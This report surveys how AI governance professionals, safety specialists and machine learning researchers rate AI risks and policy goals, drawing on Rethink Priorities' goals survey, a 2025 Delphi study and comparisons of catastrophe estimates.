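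The team suggested large security programmes with a horizon of two to five years, but events have also shortened the time available for this work. About 18 months after the survey closed, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Developers now have to protect their weights from attackers who may have models of similar ability, while much of the research that respondents called important but slow is unfinished.

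## Which goals do AI governance professionals favour?

People who work on AI governance also have to choose policy goals, such as a treaty on advanced AI or stricter liability for developers. Rethink Priorities ran the main survey of their preferences in October and November 2022, asking about 53 intermediate goals. Respondents especially favoured securing and monitoring the world's largest AI computing clusters, and convincing staff at frontier developers that advanced AI poses massive risks. They disliked goals that would mainly speed up AI.

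### Why a funder wanted the survey

Open Philanthropy, one of the biggest funders of work on AI risk, commissioned the survey. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI governance grantmaking, had written in 2021 that good projects were hard to find, partly because it was unclear which intermediate goals would help. After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field, Muehlhauser saw very little consensus among them on which goals would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe.

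Some of the disagreement was milder. For example, some people who were unenthusiastic about making governments better informed on AI thought it would have little effect, rather than that it would do harm. The difference matters to funders because a useless grant wastes money but does no further damage.

Rethink Priorities invited 229 people it expected to know about "longtermist" AI governance, which focuses on how AI will affect the long-run future. The 107 who answered (47%) described their overall plan for managing AI risk, rated the 53 goals and suggested others. They also estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and the timing of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

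Most public information about the results comes from Hear This Idea's 2023 podcast interview, *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*. Aird, who ran the survey with a colleague, thought respondents had each spent several hours on the questionnaire, compared with a median of 11 minutes in the 2023 survey of safety practices.

### From a plan to an action

Aird explained that strategy has three layers. At the top is a "theory of victory", a high-level account of how the world could get through the arrival of transformative AI safely. Below it are the intermediate goals that would help to bring this about, and below those are the actions that would achieve each goal. Aird described five leading theories, some from the survey answers and some from elsewhere:

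- Countries set up an international regime to monitor AI development and stop unsafe projects, much as treaties and inspectors limit nuclear weapons.
- The United States and its allies use their influence, including control over AI chips, to prevent unsafe development.
- Frontier developers put safety first and coordinate with one another, and governments later turn their best practices into rules.
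- One developer builds an AGI that is safe and just capable enough to end the period of greatest danger, for instance by speeding up safety research.
- Humanity muddles through with many overlapping safeguards and competent, adaptable institutions.

Under the American-led plan, the coalition would need to know who has large numbers of AI chips, so one intermediate goal is a technical means of tracking the chips and perhaps limiting their use. Someone who favours the plan would then work out which companies and agencies to approach and what to ask of them. For example, they might ask chip companies to check who their customers are, as banks do.

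Chip tracking would also help an international regime, which would have to verify that its members kept their promises. Someone undecided between the two plans therefore has more reason to support chip tracking than someone who believes in only one of them. Other goals help one plan at the expense of another. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Aird thought this probably helped the American-led plan by keeping more AI capability in the West, but probably made an international agreement harder by raising tensions. The restrictions could also have made an agreement easier by giving the United States more leverage in negotiations.

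The survey covered both theories of victory and goals, but respondents rated the goals without assuming any particular theory. A goal with an average rating of 1 could therefore have been rated 3 by some people and −1 by others because they favoured different theories. Funding that goal would be riskier than funding one that everyone rated 1.

### What respondents favoured

For each goal, respondents rated on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3 how worried or excited they would be if Open Philanthropy spent $5 million a year on it for at least five years. A high score means respondents trusted a careful funder to pursue the goal. Aird stressed that every goal could plausibly backfire, and that respondents might be much less happy to see others attempt the same goal.

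Aird named five goals as the leading ideas, without giving their scores:

- increasing the security and monitoring of very large computing clusters around the world
- getting more people at top developers in democracies to believe that AGI poses massive risks
- increasing US or UK government spending on security features in AI chips
- improving coordination between the top few developers in democracies
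- reducing the likelihood and intensity of conflict between great powers

Other goals in roughly the top 15 included more government spending on safety research, stronger liability for harm caused by AI products, a better database of AI incidents, and norms against publishing every research result straight away. Respondents disliked more government spending on AI research in general. The team had expected this, and had deliberately included some goals it thought were bad to show people pursuing them that their colleagues had doubts.

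The list left out most of the goals the team considered bad ideas. It also left out nearly all forecasting work and efforts to recruit and train more people for the field, which Aird considered very important but too broad or too obviously good to need a rating. Their absence from the top of the ranking is therefore not evidence of how much respondents valued them.

Respondents could also propose their own goals. Several suggested supporting organisations that audit AI developers or their models, an idea that won almost unanimous support in the survey of safety practices the following spring. Others wanted to slow progress in AI capabilities, help policymakers make better decisions, or run exercises that explore how AI might develop.

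Aird saw the results as a mandate to start work on some goals, provided that people first checked their specific plans with others. That is progress compared with Muehlhauser's account, but respondents still disagreed considerably. The standard deviation of the ratings was about 1.3, which is equivalent to about 0.87 on the five-point scale of the later thresholds survey. The most divisive statement in that survey had a standard deviation not much higher, at 0.97. If a goal's average rating was 1 and the answers followed a bell curve with this survey's spread of 1.3, about one respondent in eight would have been worried about it.

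The team also asked how likely further research or debate was to change each answer. On average, respondents put themselves near the middle of the scale. This supports more research on the disputed goals, since better arguments may change respondents' minds.

The answers also reflect their timing, since respondents gave them before the release of ChatGPT and the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had ties to the effective altruism movement. The team later acknowledged in a comment on Rethink Priorities' survey announcement that readers might find odd omissions. Almost everyone answered after the new chip export controls, which may have drawn attention to computing power. Aird doubted that this explained the result, because people at a private strategy meeting the month before had already been enthusiastic about such goals.

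### Results with conditions attached

Rethink Priorities did not include the results in its public announcement. Readers had to request access to a folder with a summary, and the team expected them to follow a policy on sharing what they read. The team approved all requests, generally within 24 hours. It later opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept the sharing policy. It made the change partly because its view of the risks and benefits had changed and partly because it had reached the limit on individual access.

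The interview is a limited substitute for the full results. Aird spoke informally and hedged several figures. The interview also gives no average for any single goal, so listeners can't tell whether the fifth goal was rated much higher than the fifteenth, or whether a few strong opponents lowered a popular goal's average.

Open data let readers catch mistakes, such as the doubtful headline finding about developers' staff in the 2023 survey of safety practices. Anyone with the link can look for similar problems in the survey of goals, but the sharing policy affects how they can present what they find. Meanwhile, claims that "experts support" a goal can circulate among people who never open the folder. Restricting results can still be reasonable, for example if specialists are franker about politically sensitive goals when they don't expect newspapers to publish the scores.

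### Polling or working backwards?

Some people think a poll is the wrong way to find good goals. They think strategists should start from the outcome they want, such as humanity surviving the arrival of advanced AI, and work backwards to what has to happen first. Strategists should then look for obstacles, ask others to criticise the plan and gather information about the available options. This might reveal a valuable goal that nobody has considered, whereas ratings can only compare goals already on a list. A poll could still show people what their colleagues think, though not whether those colleagues are right.

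Several groups have taken roughly this approach. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, defines a theory of victory as a lasting state of safety plus a plausible strategy for reaching it. It discusses three: a global moratorium on AI beyond a certain level, a single well-controlled AI system or agency with the power to keep the world safe, and deliberately developing defensive technology faster than offensive technology. It suggests favouring actions that serve several theories, or committing to one theory if there are none. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, also starts from high-level scenarios and examines what would make each one viable.

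Choosing goals by working backwards requires assumptions on which informed people differ, so they will end up with different goals. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, describe nine strategies and attribute the choice between them partly to uncertainty about how fast AI will progress and how much it will change international politics. A survey can at least show which goals informed people dispute, and researchers can use follow-up interviews to find out why. Muehlhauser noted that private strategy work had usually failed to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions.

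Finding out what colleagues think can also help people avoid harmful actions. Suppose ten people each consider an action that would be harmful, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Aird described this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, on the Hear This Idea podcast and recommended talking to others before acting. The most optimistic person gets a similar warning from a poll, but only if they see the results, which is a further drawback of restricting them.

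Even so, the objection is right that the ratings don't show which plan a goal is meant to serve, which is this survey's main weakness. A funder still has to work that out. Where the two approaches can be compared, they agree to some extent. Delaney and colleagues found that better cybersecurity at AI developers was desirable under almost all of their nine strategies, and security was prominent among the survey's top goals. They also found that increasing the American lead over China was less valuable in strategies for preserving an international balance of power.

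### Later surveys

"AI governance professional" can also mean someone who makes sure that a company uses AI responsibly and legally. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report* (2025) surveys staffing and skills in this kind of work. All Tech Is Human gathered the concerns of 275 people during 2025 for *The Missing Foundation in AI Governance*. Neither group of respondents is comparable to the one Rethink Priorities chose.

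Civil society organisations have also set priorities. Renaissance Numérique (2025) and The Future Society collected proposals from 61 participants, condensed them into ten priorities and invited organisations to rank them in February 2025; 44 responded. Because participants suggested the priorities, the organisers had less control over the options than Rethink Priorities did, although they still decided which proposals to merge.

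The interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* came closer to theories of victory. In the part published as *What should AI safety be trying to achieve*, the 17 participants imagined that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe and explained how it had done so. Eight mentioned technical solutions, seven regulation, six spreading concern about safety among AI developers, and four a better scientific understanding of AI. Two said they were unenthusiastic about regulation. These counts are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview. One participant, Richard Ngo, mostly declined to work backwards from success, arguing that plans in science constantly fail and that understanding helps in ways nobody can predict.

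The February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covered a wider range of priorities. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state. This goal's average rating was 0.78 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.14 for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for the latter goal, while those who expected it later leaned towards fewer.

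When asked to choose up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, respondents most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and China–US relations. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth. If everyone had picked three at random, about 21% would have chosen each sub-field. Respondents may still have considered technical research important but thought it already had enough money.

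One commenter objected that the organisers' reading list had included memos calling for more attention to AI-enabled seizures of power. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos, and that attendees' own votes had made such memos prominent.

Some preferences resemble those of 2022, when survey respondents wanted to reduce conflict between great powers. They were also keen to spread concern about AI risk within companies and governments, which surprised Aird. But the two surveys had different questions and respondents, so they can't show whether support for these goals has grown.

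## What do experts conclude when they see each other's reasons?

In most of the surveys described so far, respondents answered once and never learned why others disagreed with them. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several anonymous rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. Saeri and colleagues ran one with 272 experts in late 2025. The panel mostly agreed that developers of general-purpose AI and governments should deal with the risks. The experts still disagreed widely about how likely a catastrophe is, but for 18 of 24 risks, their average estimate was above a 10% chance within five years if current practice continues.

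### How a Delphi study works

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In an experiment that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions production by a set amount. They answered a series of questionnaires without debating the question face to face.

A typical study has these steps:

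1. The organisers recruit a panel and send everyone the same questions.
2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
3. The organisers send back a summary of all the answers and reasons, without names.
4. The experts keep or revise their answers.
5. The organisers repeat steps 3 and 4 until the answers settle or a fixed number of rounds is over.

Anonymity makes it easier for experts to contradict a famous colleague or change their minds without embarrassment. Sharing reasons should remove disagreements that come from misunderstanding and leave the substantive ones. For example, one expert might count all online fraud as AI-related, while another counts only fraud that would be impossible without AI. After reading each other's reasons, they can agree on a definition, and their estimates may move closer. Any disagreement about how fast AI will improve should remain.

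The main weakness is that people can converge for bad reasons. An expert who sees that most of the panel disagrees may move towards the majority to avoid writing another defence, or may assume that so many colleagues must know something. In the ratings, this looks the same as persuasion. The average can also shift because dissenters leave. Suppose 80 of 100 experts put a risk at 10% and the other 20 put it at 50%, for an average of 18%. If 15 of the 20 drop out, the average falls to about 12%, although nobody has changed their mind.

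### Three rounds on 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland, took their 24 risks from a database that sorts more than 1,700 risks from earlier frameworks. The 24 include toxic content, loss of privacy, misaligned AI and races between developers. Experts skipped risks outside their expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

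The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Panellists saw charts of everyone's ratings, the anonymous comments, and AI-written summaries of those comments. The questionnaire kept each person's earlier answers filled in. This saved time, but panellists who left an answer unchanged might have weighed the objections and rejected them, or might have skipped the question.

The supplement describes feedback on vulnerability in the second and third rounds, but on severity only in the third. If the study ran that way, panellists had only one chance to revise their probabilities of catastrophe after seeing other people's.

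The severity scale had five levels, each defined for ten areas of harm. At the top level, "catastrophic", the definitions included:

- more than a million deaths
- a financial loss of $100 billion or more
- the collapse of infrastructure across a continent
- global democratic collapse or a permanent authoritarian regime
- a total surveillance state

The next level down, "severe", covered up to a million deaths or losses of $100 million to $10 billion. After pilot testing, the team had raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion each year. This left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one panellist asked which to choose for a loss in that range.

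The "business as usual" scenario meant current practice with no added measures specific to AI, and the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario meant cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledged that experts may have imagined different policies.

### What the panel estimated

The table shows the average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 for five of the risks. The team published the size of the reduction for misalignment, which implies a starting probability of about 17%.

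| Risk | Experts in this area | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could fall under both.

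Five risks stayed above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Power centralisation, inequality and environmental harm depend heavily on how much AI people build and who owns it, and safeguards on a model hardly affect either. Panellists argued, for example, that the companies developing AI are also best placed to capture its benefits, which makes their advantage hard to reverse.

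Competitive dynamics had the largest fall relative to its starting point. One panellist thought a little coordination could ease the race, for instance if developers jointly owned an insurance company that set minimum safety standards for its members. But the team didn't ask which measures would bring the reductions, a question Uuk and colleagues had asked their respondents in a single round. Some of the largest falls may also have occurred only because those risks started higher.

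The estimates are too imprecise for small differences between risks to mean much. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities under business as usual ran from 16.9% to 26.4%. If the intervals under pragmatic mitigations were even half as wide, the data could not distinguish the risks at 11% or 12% from misalignment at 9%. The five highest average severity ratings were also close, ranging from 3.44 to 3.49 on the five-point scale.

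Even with mitigations, panellists put the average chance of catastrophe at 5% or more for each of the 24 risks. The question format may partly explain this. Psychologists have found that people who divide probability among listed categories tend towards an even split, so a panellist who considered a catastrophe nearly impossible might still have given it a few percentage points.

The team also asked panellists to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Only 26.8% chose the top risk, weapons and cyberattacks, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1%). If everyone had picked three at random, 12.5% would have chosen each risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but 20th by severity, perhaps because panellists were worried about gradual harms that the severity scale captured poorly.

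### Who should act, and who would be harmed

Panellists rated how responsible each of seven groups was for addressing each risk and how vulnerable each group was to it. Developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) had median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for most risks. Panellists rated AI users and people affected by other people's use of AI, such as job applicants, as the most vulnerable. They rated companies that supply computing power and data among the least vulnerable. They also rated information, finance and national security as the most exposed of 14 economic sectors.

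Saeri and colleagues see an incentive problem, because those best placed to prevent harm would not suffer most of it. They acknowledge that the same is true of aviation and medicines, where engineers and regulators protect the public. In those industries, binding standards and liability give companies a reason to be careful. They argue that comparable rules for AI are missing or new.

Agreement was strongest at the extremes. When the median rating was 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), 81% of the results met the team's standard for consensus, compared with 14% when it was 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). The standard required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and a majority to be on the median itself (more than 60% according to the paper, more than 50% according to its supplement). The second condition is easier to meet at the extremes, because a median of 5 requires at least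 half the raters to choose 5, which nearly satisfies it, while a median of 3 is possible even if few people chose 3. But the first condition is harder to meet there, since only ratings of 4 and 5 are within one point of 5, so the definition alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

Some of the remaining disagreement was about the word "responsible". A single rating covered who is able to address a risk, who ought to, and who contributes to the harm. One panellist compared regulators to judges, who hold criminals responsible but are not responsible for the crimes, and rated them "minimally responsible" for fraud. Another rated governance actors highly because only they can set binding standards. These two panellists may agree completely about what regulators should do. A Delphi study should clear up this kind of misunderstanding, but this one persisted after the panellists exchanged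 comments.

Other panellists disagreed about who is responsible for discrimination. One argued that users should bear more responsibility than developers, because a knife maker is not to blame for stabbings and could prevent them only by making blunt knives. Another blamed the companies that supply computing power and models, because they decide how much it costs to check a system for bias. More data would not settle this disagreement, because it depends on how people think blame should be shared along a supply chain.

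### How far did answers move?

The paper doesn't report how far ratings moved between rounds, though the team published its data, so others could calculate this. The published comments show that at least some panellists changed their answers because of what they read. One moved schools and universities from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to failures among interacting AI agents. Another raised their severity rating for competitive dynamics after reading other experts' comments, reasoning that a race could lead developers to cut corners on safety.

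Others kept their original view. One wrote that, whatever the consensus, every group was at least highly vulnerable to false information because nobody has a reliable way to check facts at scale. The team selected three to five comments per risk, partly for clarity and variety, so we can't tell from them how common either response was.

Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds and 58 (21%) did not. The paper doesn't compare the two groups' views, so it is unclear whether dissenters were more likely to leave. Dropout may also have affected some results more than others. Some results seem to include answers from people who later left, because the number of people who rated each risk matches the number among all 272 who claimed expertise in it. But the percentages for top concerns fit a total of 213 people, about the number who finished.

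The panel does not seem to have moved strongly towards a single view. Saeri and colleagues found that experts still gave very different probabilities of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment. Exchanging reasons may have made these differences clearer.

### What the 21.5% means

The 21.5% figure for dangerous capabilities is the average of the probabilities individual experts gave, not the share of experts who expect a catastrophe. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) wrongly reports that "one in five" scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, though the article's description correctly mentions a 20% chance. MIT's *Delphi findings*, the project's own results page, could lead readers to the same mistake because it labels the figures as the percentage of experts "who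 chose Catastrophic".

Panellists differed most over the chance of catastrophe, and an average can hide such a split, as it can with agreement scores. If 80 of 100 experts gave a probability of 5% and the other 20 gave 90%, the average would be 22% but the median would be 5%.

The definition of "catastrophic" includes both a million deaths and a $100 billion loss, which are harms of very different sizes. US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million or more when they assess rules. At that rate, a million deaths equal at least $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms at each level may not be equivalent. Readers who picture a million deaths will find the headline more alarming than those who picture a $100 billion loss, and the results don't show which harm most panellists had in mind.

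Some panellists even got the financial threshold wrong. In published comments on fraud, false information and cyberattacks, they gave the catastrophic level as $20 billion a year instead of $100 billion. One argued that AI-assisted scams had already passed $20 billion. Anyone who used this lower threshold would have put too many points in the top box.

The scale also counts losses without subtracting benefits. One panellist noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. How much of the risk AI adds is also unclear. Commenting on the team's announcement, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes and not only AI. Grilo suggested that if they would hardly change, AI may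 have become associated with these dangers without increasing them. The survey had no scenario without AI to test this.

The panellists were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but by that standard an estimate of about 2% would be consistent with 21.5%. The platform question they cite also used different thresholds (1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss).

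Adding the risks together would be wrong, because the categories overlap and one event could count under several of them. Treating 18 risks as independent, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe, would give an 85% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁸). MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures. The press release also quotes Neil Thompson, a senior member of the team, who called the findings "a call to arms" and said that such risks would be considered intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. That comparison is loose. Safety limits in those industries mostly concern deaths and accidents, and engineers can check them partly against failure records, whereas these estimates are beliefs about many kinds of harm.

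Many panellists are also co-authors, so the paper's long list of 188 authors is not separate support for its conclusions. Panellists answered anonymously, which limits any effect of co-authorship on the ratings. Five of the authors formed the core team that designed and analysed the study. Two of the others work for Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded the research. The bank reviewed the design but, according to the paper, did not influence the data or the analysis.

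The estimates still have some value as evidence that the panel is seriously concerned about many risks, though they are weaker evidence of the probability of any particular one. Even if the true averages were half as high, an informed panel would be giving several kinds of large-scale harm about a one in ten chance of occurring within five years.

### A Delphi study that looked for disagreement

Some questions, such as how much say citizens should have over AI, have no correct answer. For these, researchers can use a Policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method from around 1970 designed to map the range of opinions and the assumptions behind them. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used one in *Governing rapid technological change* to study the future of AI governance in Europe.

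They invited 203 experts in spring 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both, so 29 people took part in total. Most came from universities, think tanks and EU institutions. The second questionnaire mentioned general findings from the first but did not include the full results, and respondents were not asked to revise their answers. The study is therefore closer to two linked surveys than to the process Saeri and colleagues followed, and it can't show whether reading other people's reasons changed anyone's mind.

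Its most useful feature was asking separately how likely and how desirable each development was. Of the 21 or 22 people who answered each question, 18 wanted strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade, but only six thought it likely. Eighteen expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up, and nobody wanted that. Saeri and colleagues' panel never estimated which of the study's two scenarios was more likely, but the European answers suggest that many experts would not assume that effective international measures will arrive in time.

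In the second round, 15 of 18 respondents said it was important to have enough resources for enforcement if the EU's rules are to stay effective as technology changes. Only half said the same of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Four in five opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation, but only one respondent in that round worked in industry.

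The team found more agreement, or at least neutrality, than it had expected. Part of that result comes from how it defined consensus. For example, 41% of respondents thought safety concerns were unlikely to lead to severe restrictions on larger models, and 41% were neutral. The team combined the two groups and reported high consensus. Divisions were clearer in the written comments, especially between people worried about harms in the next few years and people worried about threats to humanity's survival. One respondent called the focus on safety partly reductive but thought it could make international cooperation possible.

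### Agreement by joint drafting

A group can also exchange reasons by writing a document together. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of the 2026 edition, began as a draft that a committee of eight researchers prepared from the *International AI Safety Report* and existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The committee sent the draft to everyone attending a conference in Singapore in April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it. After several rounds of written and spoken feedback, the committee published the final version on 8 May.

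The document divides technical research into three unranked areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. Joint drafting makes ranking difficult because the easiest way to satisfy someone who wants another topic is to add it, while moving one topic up means moving another down. The committee tried to include participants' suggestions and terminology and to record points of broad consensus. Unlike a Delphi study, the document has no ratings, so readers can't tell whether everyone enthusiastically supported a topic or only a few people did and nobody objected.

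The process was better suited to finding work that rivals could share. Participants included staff from competing American developers and researchers from leading Chinese institutions. The document identifies "areas of mutual interest", where competing companies and countries would still benefit from sharing results, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. Its first example is carefully defined risk thresholds.

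## How do specialists differ from machine learning researchers in general?

Machine learning researchers in general disagree with safety and governance specialists more about how dangerous AI is than about whether basic precautions are worthwhile. On average, they consider an AI catastrophe less likely than specialists do, and few of them know the vocabulary of AI safety well. But they also want more safety research, and they want institutions to check research for possible harms before publishing it.

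### How likely is a catastrophe?

In 2020, Clarke and colleagues asked 75 safety and governance researchers for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, defined as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Bensinger put two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered (*"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, 2021).

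AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine learning researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the newest published survey, which 2,778 people answered in October 2023. All of them had recently published at one of six leading venues.

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
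| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | 75 safety and governance researchers | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | A future drastically worse than it could have been, because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 machine learning authors who got this wording | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% |

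The two groups of specialists differed more from each other than Clarke's respondents did from the machine learning authors. Grace and colleagues worded their question three ways, and the median answer to one version was 10%, the same as in Clarke's survey. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the machine learning authors gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, so many of them were at least as worried as the typical specialist in 2020.

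The questions are not equivalent, though. Clarke and colleagues counted futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it permanently falls far short of its potential. This broad definition should have raised the estimates. But respondents chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have lowered the estimates by making low answers seem normal.

Bensinger let respondents give any probability and did not ask about deliberate misuse of AI. But the survey was titled "Existential risk from AI", and Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. Both facts may have attracted worried people or influenced their answers. Bensinger warned that people's views may have affected whether they replied. MIRI staff gave a median of 70%, but they were only five of the 27 respondents who named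 an employer. The median among respondents from other named organisations was still 26%.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a poll from 2012 to 2014 that asked different kinds of researcher the same question. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, compared with around 7% for people in ordinary technical research. Philosophers of AI are not the same group as today's safety specialists, but the result suggests that a gap existed before the field had many professionals, and that differences in question wording are not its only cause.

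The estimates from the 2025 Delphi study do not belong in this comparison, because they covered only five years and counted much smaller catastrophes.

Researchers can also appear less worried when they have to name their own concerns. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concluded that the answers suggest they are not. However, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could still name misinformation as the bigger worry because it is already happening. More than half of the AI Impacts respondents thought misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The two surveys are compatible because one measured people's biggest worry and the other measured how likely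 they think the worst outcome is.

### What should be done?

Both groups want more work on safety. In the 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers, a strong majority thought AI safety research should be a priority. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found broad agreement that research on minimising AI risks should be a higher priority than it was. Specialists in the 2023 survey of safety practices strongly agreed that a significant share of developers' staff should work on safety.

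A strong majority of the 524 machine learning researchers and nearly all the specialists in 2023 also supported reviewing research for possible harms before publication. The specialists were asked what a few frontier developers should do, while the researchers were asked about machine learning institutions in general. Many of the researchers would have had to submit their own papers to such a review, which makes their support more impressive.

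The 524 researchers trusted international organisations such as the UN and the EU to shape the development of AI more than the American public did. Respondents to the thresholds survey preferred broad panels to governments or companies acting alone. Both groups seem comfortable with institutions that represent more than one country or company, but their answers can't be compared closely, because trusting an organisation to have a good influence is different from giving it the power to set limits.

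Specialists and machine learning researchers probably differ more over the pace of development. In 2024, more than 60% of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. In the University College London survey that summer, about four in ten AI researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% supported it, according to Tech Brew (2025). Many of those four in ten may still reject a pause, because opposing maximum speed is a much weaker position than supporting a pause.

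The size of this gap is uncertain because AE Studio recruited its respondents mostly through an online forum and the University College London survey had a response rate of only 4%, compared with 15% for AI Impacts' 2023 survey, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. General researchers may also have become more cautious since then. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That is closer to the alignment researchers' view, although "slowing" includes much milder steps than "dramatically slowing".

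*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at frontier developers and universities about AI systems that could take over the work of AI researchers. Nearly all of them agreed on transparency as a way to manage the risks, but they were split over regulatory red lines, whereas respondents to the thresholds survey favoured a pause when a model crosses one. The interviews covered a single kind of AI and too few people to measure the difference between the two groups. Still, together with the answers on pace, they suggest that agreement is strongest on measures that produce knowledge, such as research, review and disclosure, and weaker on measures that would stop or slow development.

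Machine learning researchers can support precautions while being optimistic about AI. In the University College London survey, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9% thought the opposite. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

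### How well do they know the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether AI experts knew some basic ideas from AI safety and whether those who did were more concerned. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning.

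| Idea | What it means | Know it well or fairly well | Only heard of it, or never heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Evaluating and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 21% | 63% |
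| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

In Field's survey, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and others knew a little about it. The abstract therefore overstates their ignorance when it reports that only 21% "had heard of" the concept. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with established machine learning topics outside safety, with about 41% knowing almost nothing about Markov random fields and 43% about empirical risk minimisation. Researchers specialise, and many do not know technical terms from outside their own area.

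Respondents also rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average for each group.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
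| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
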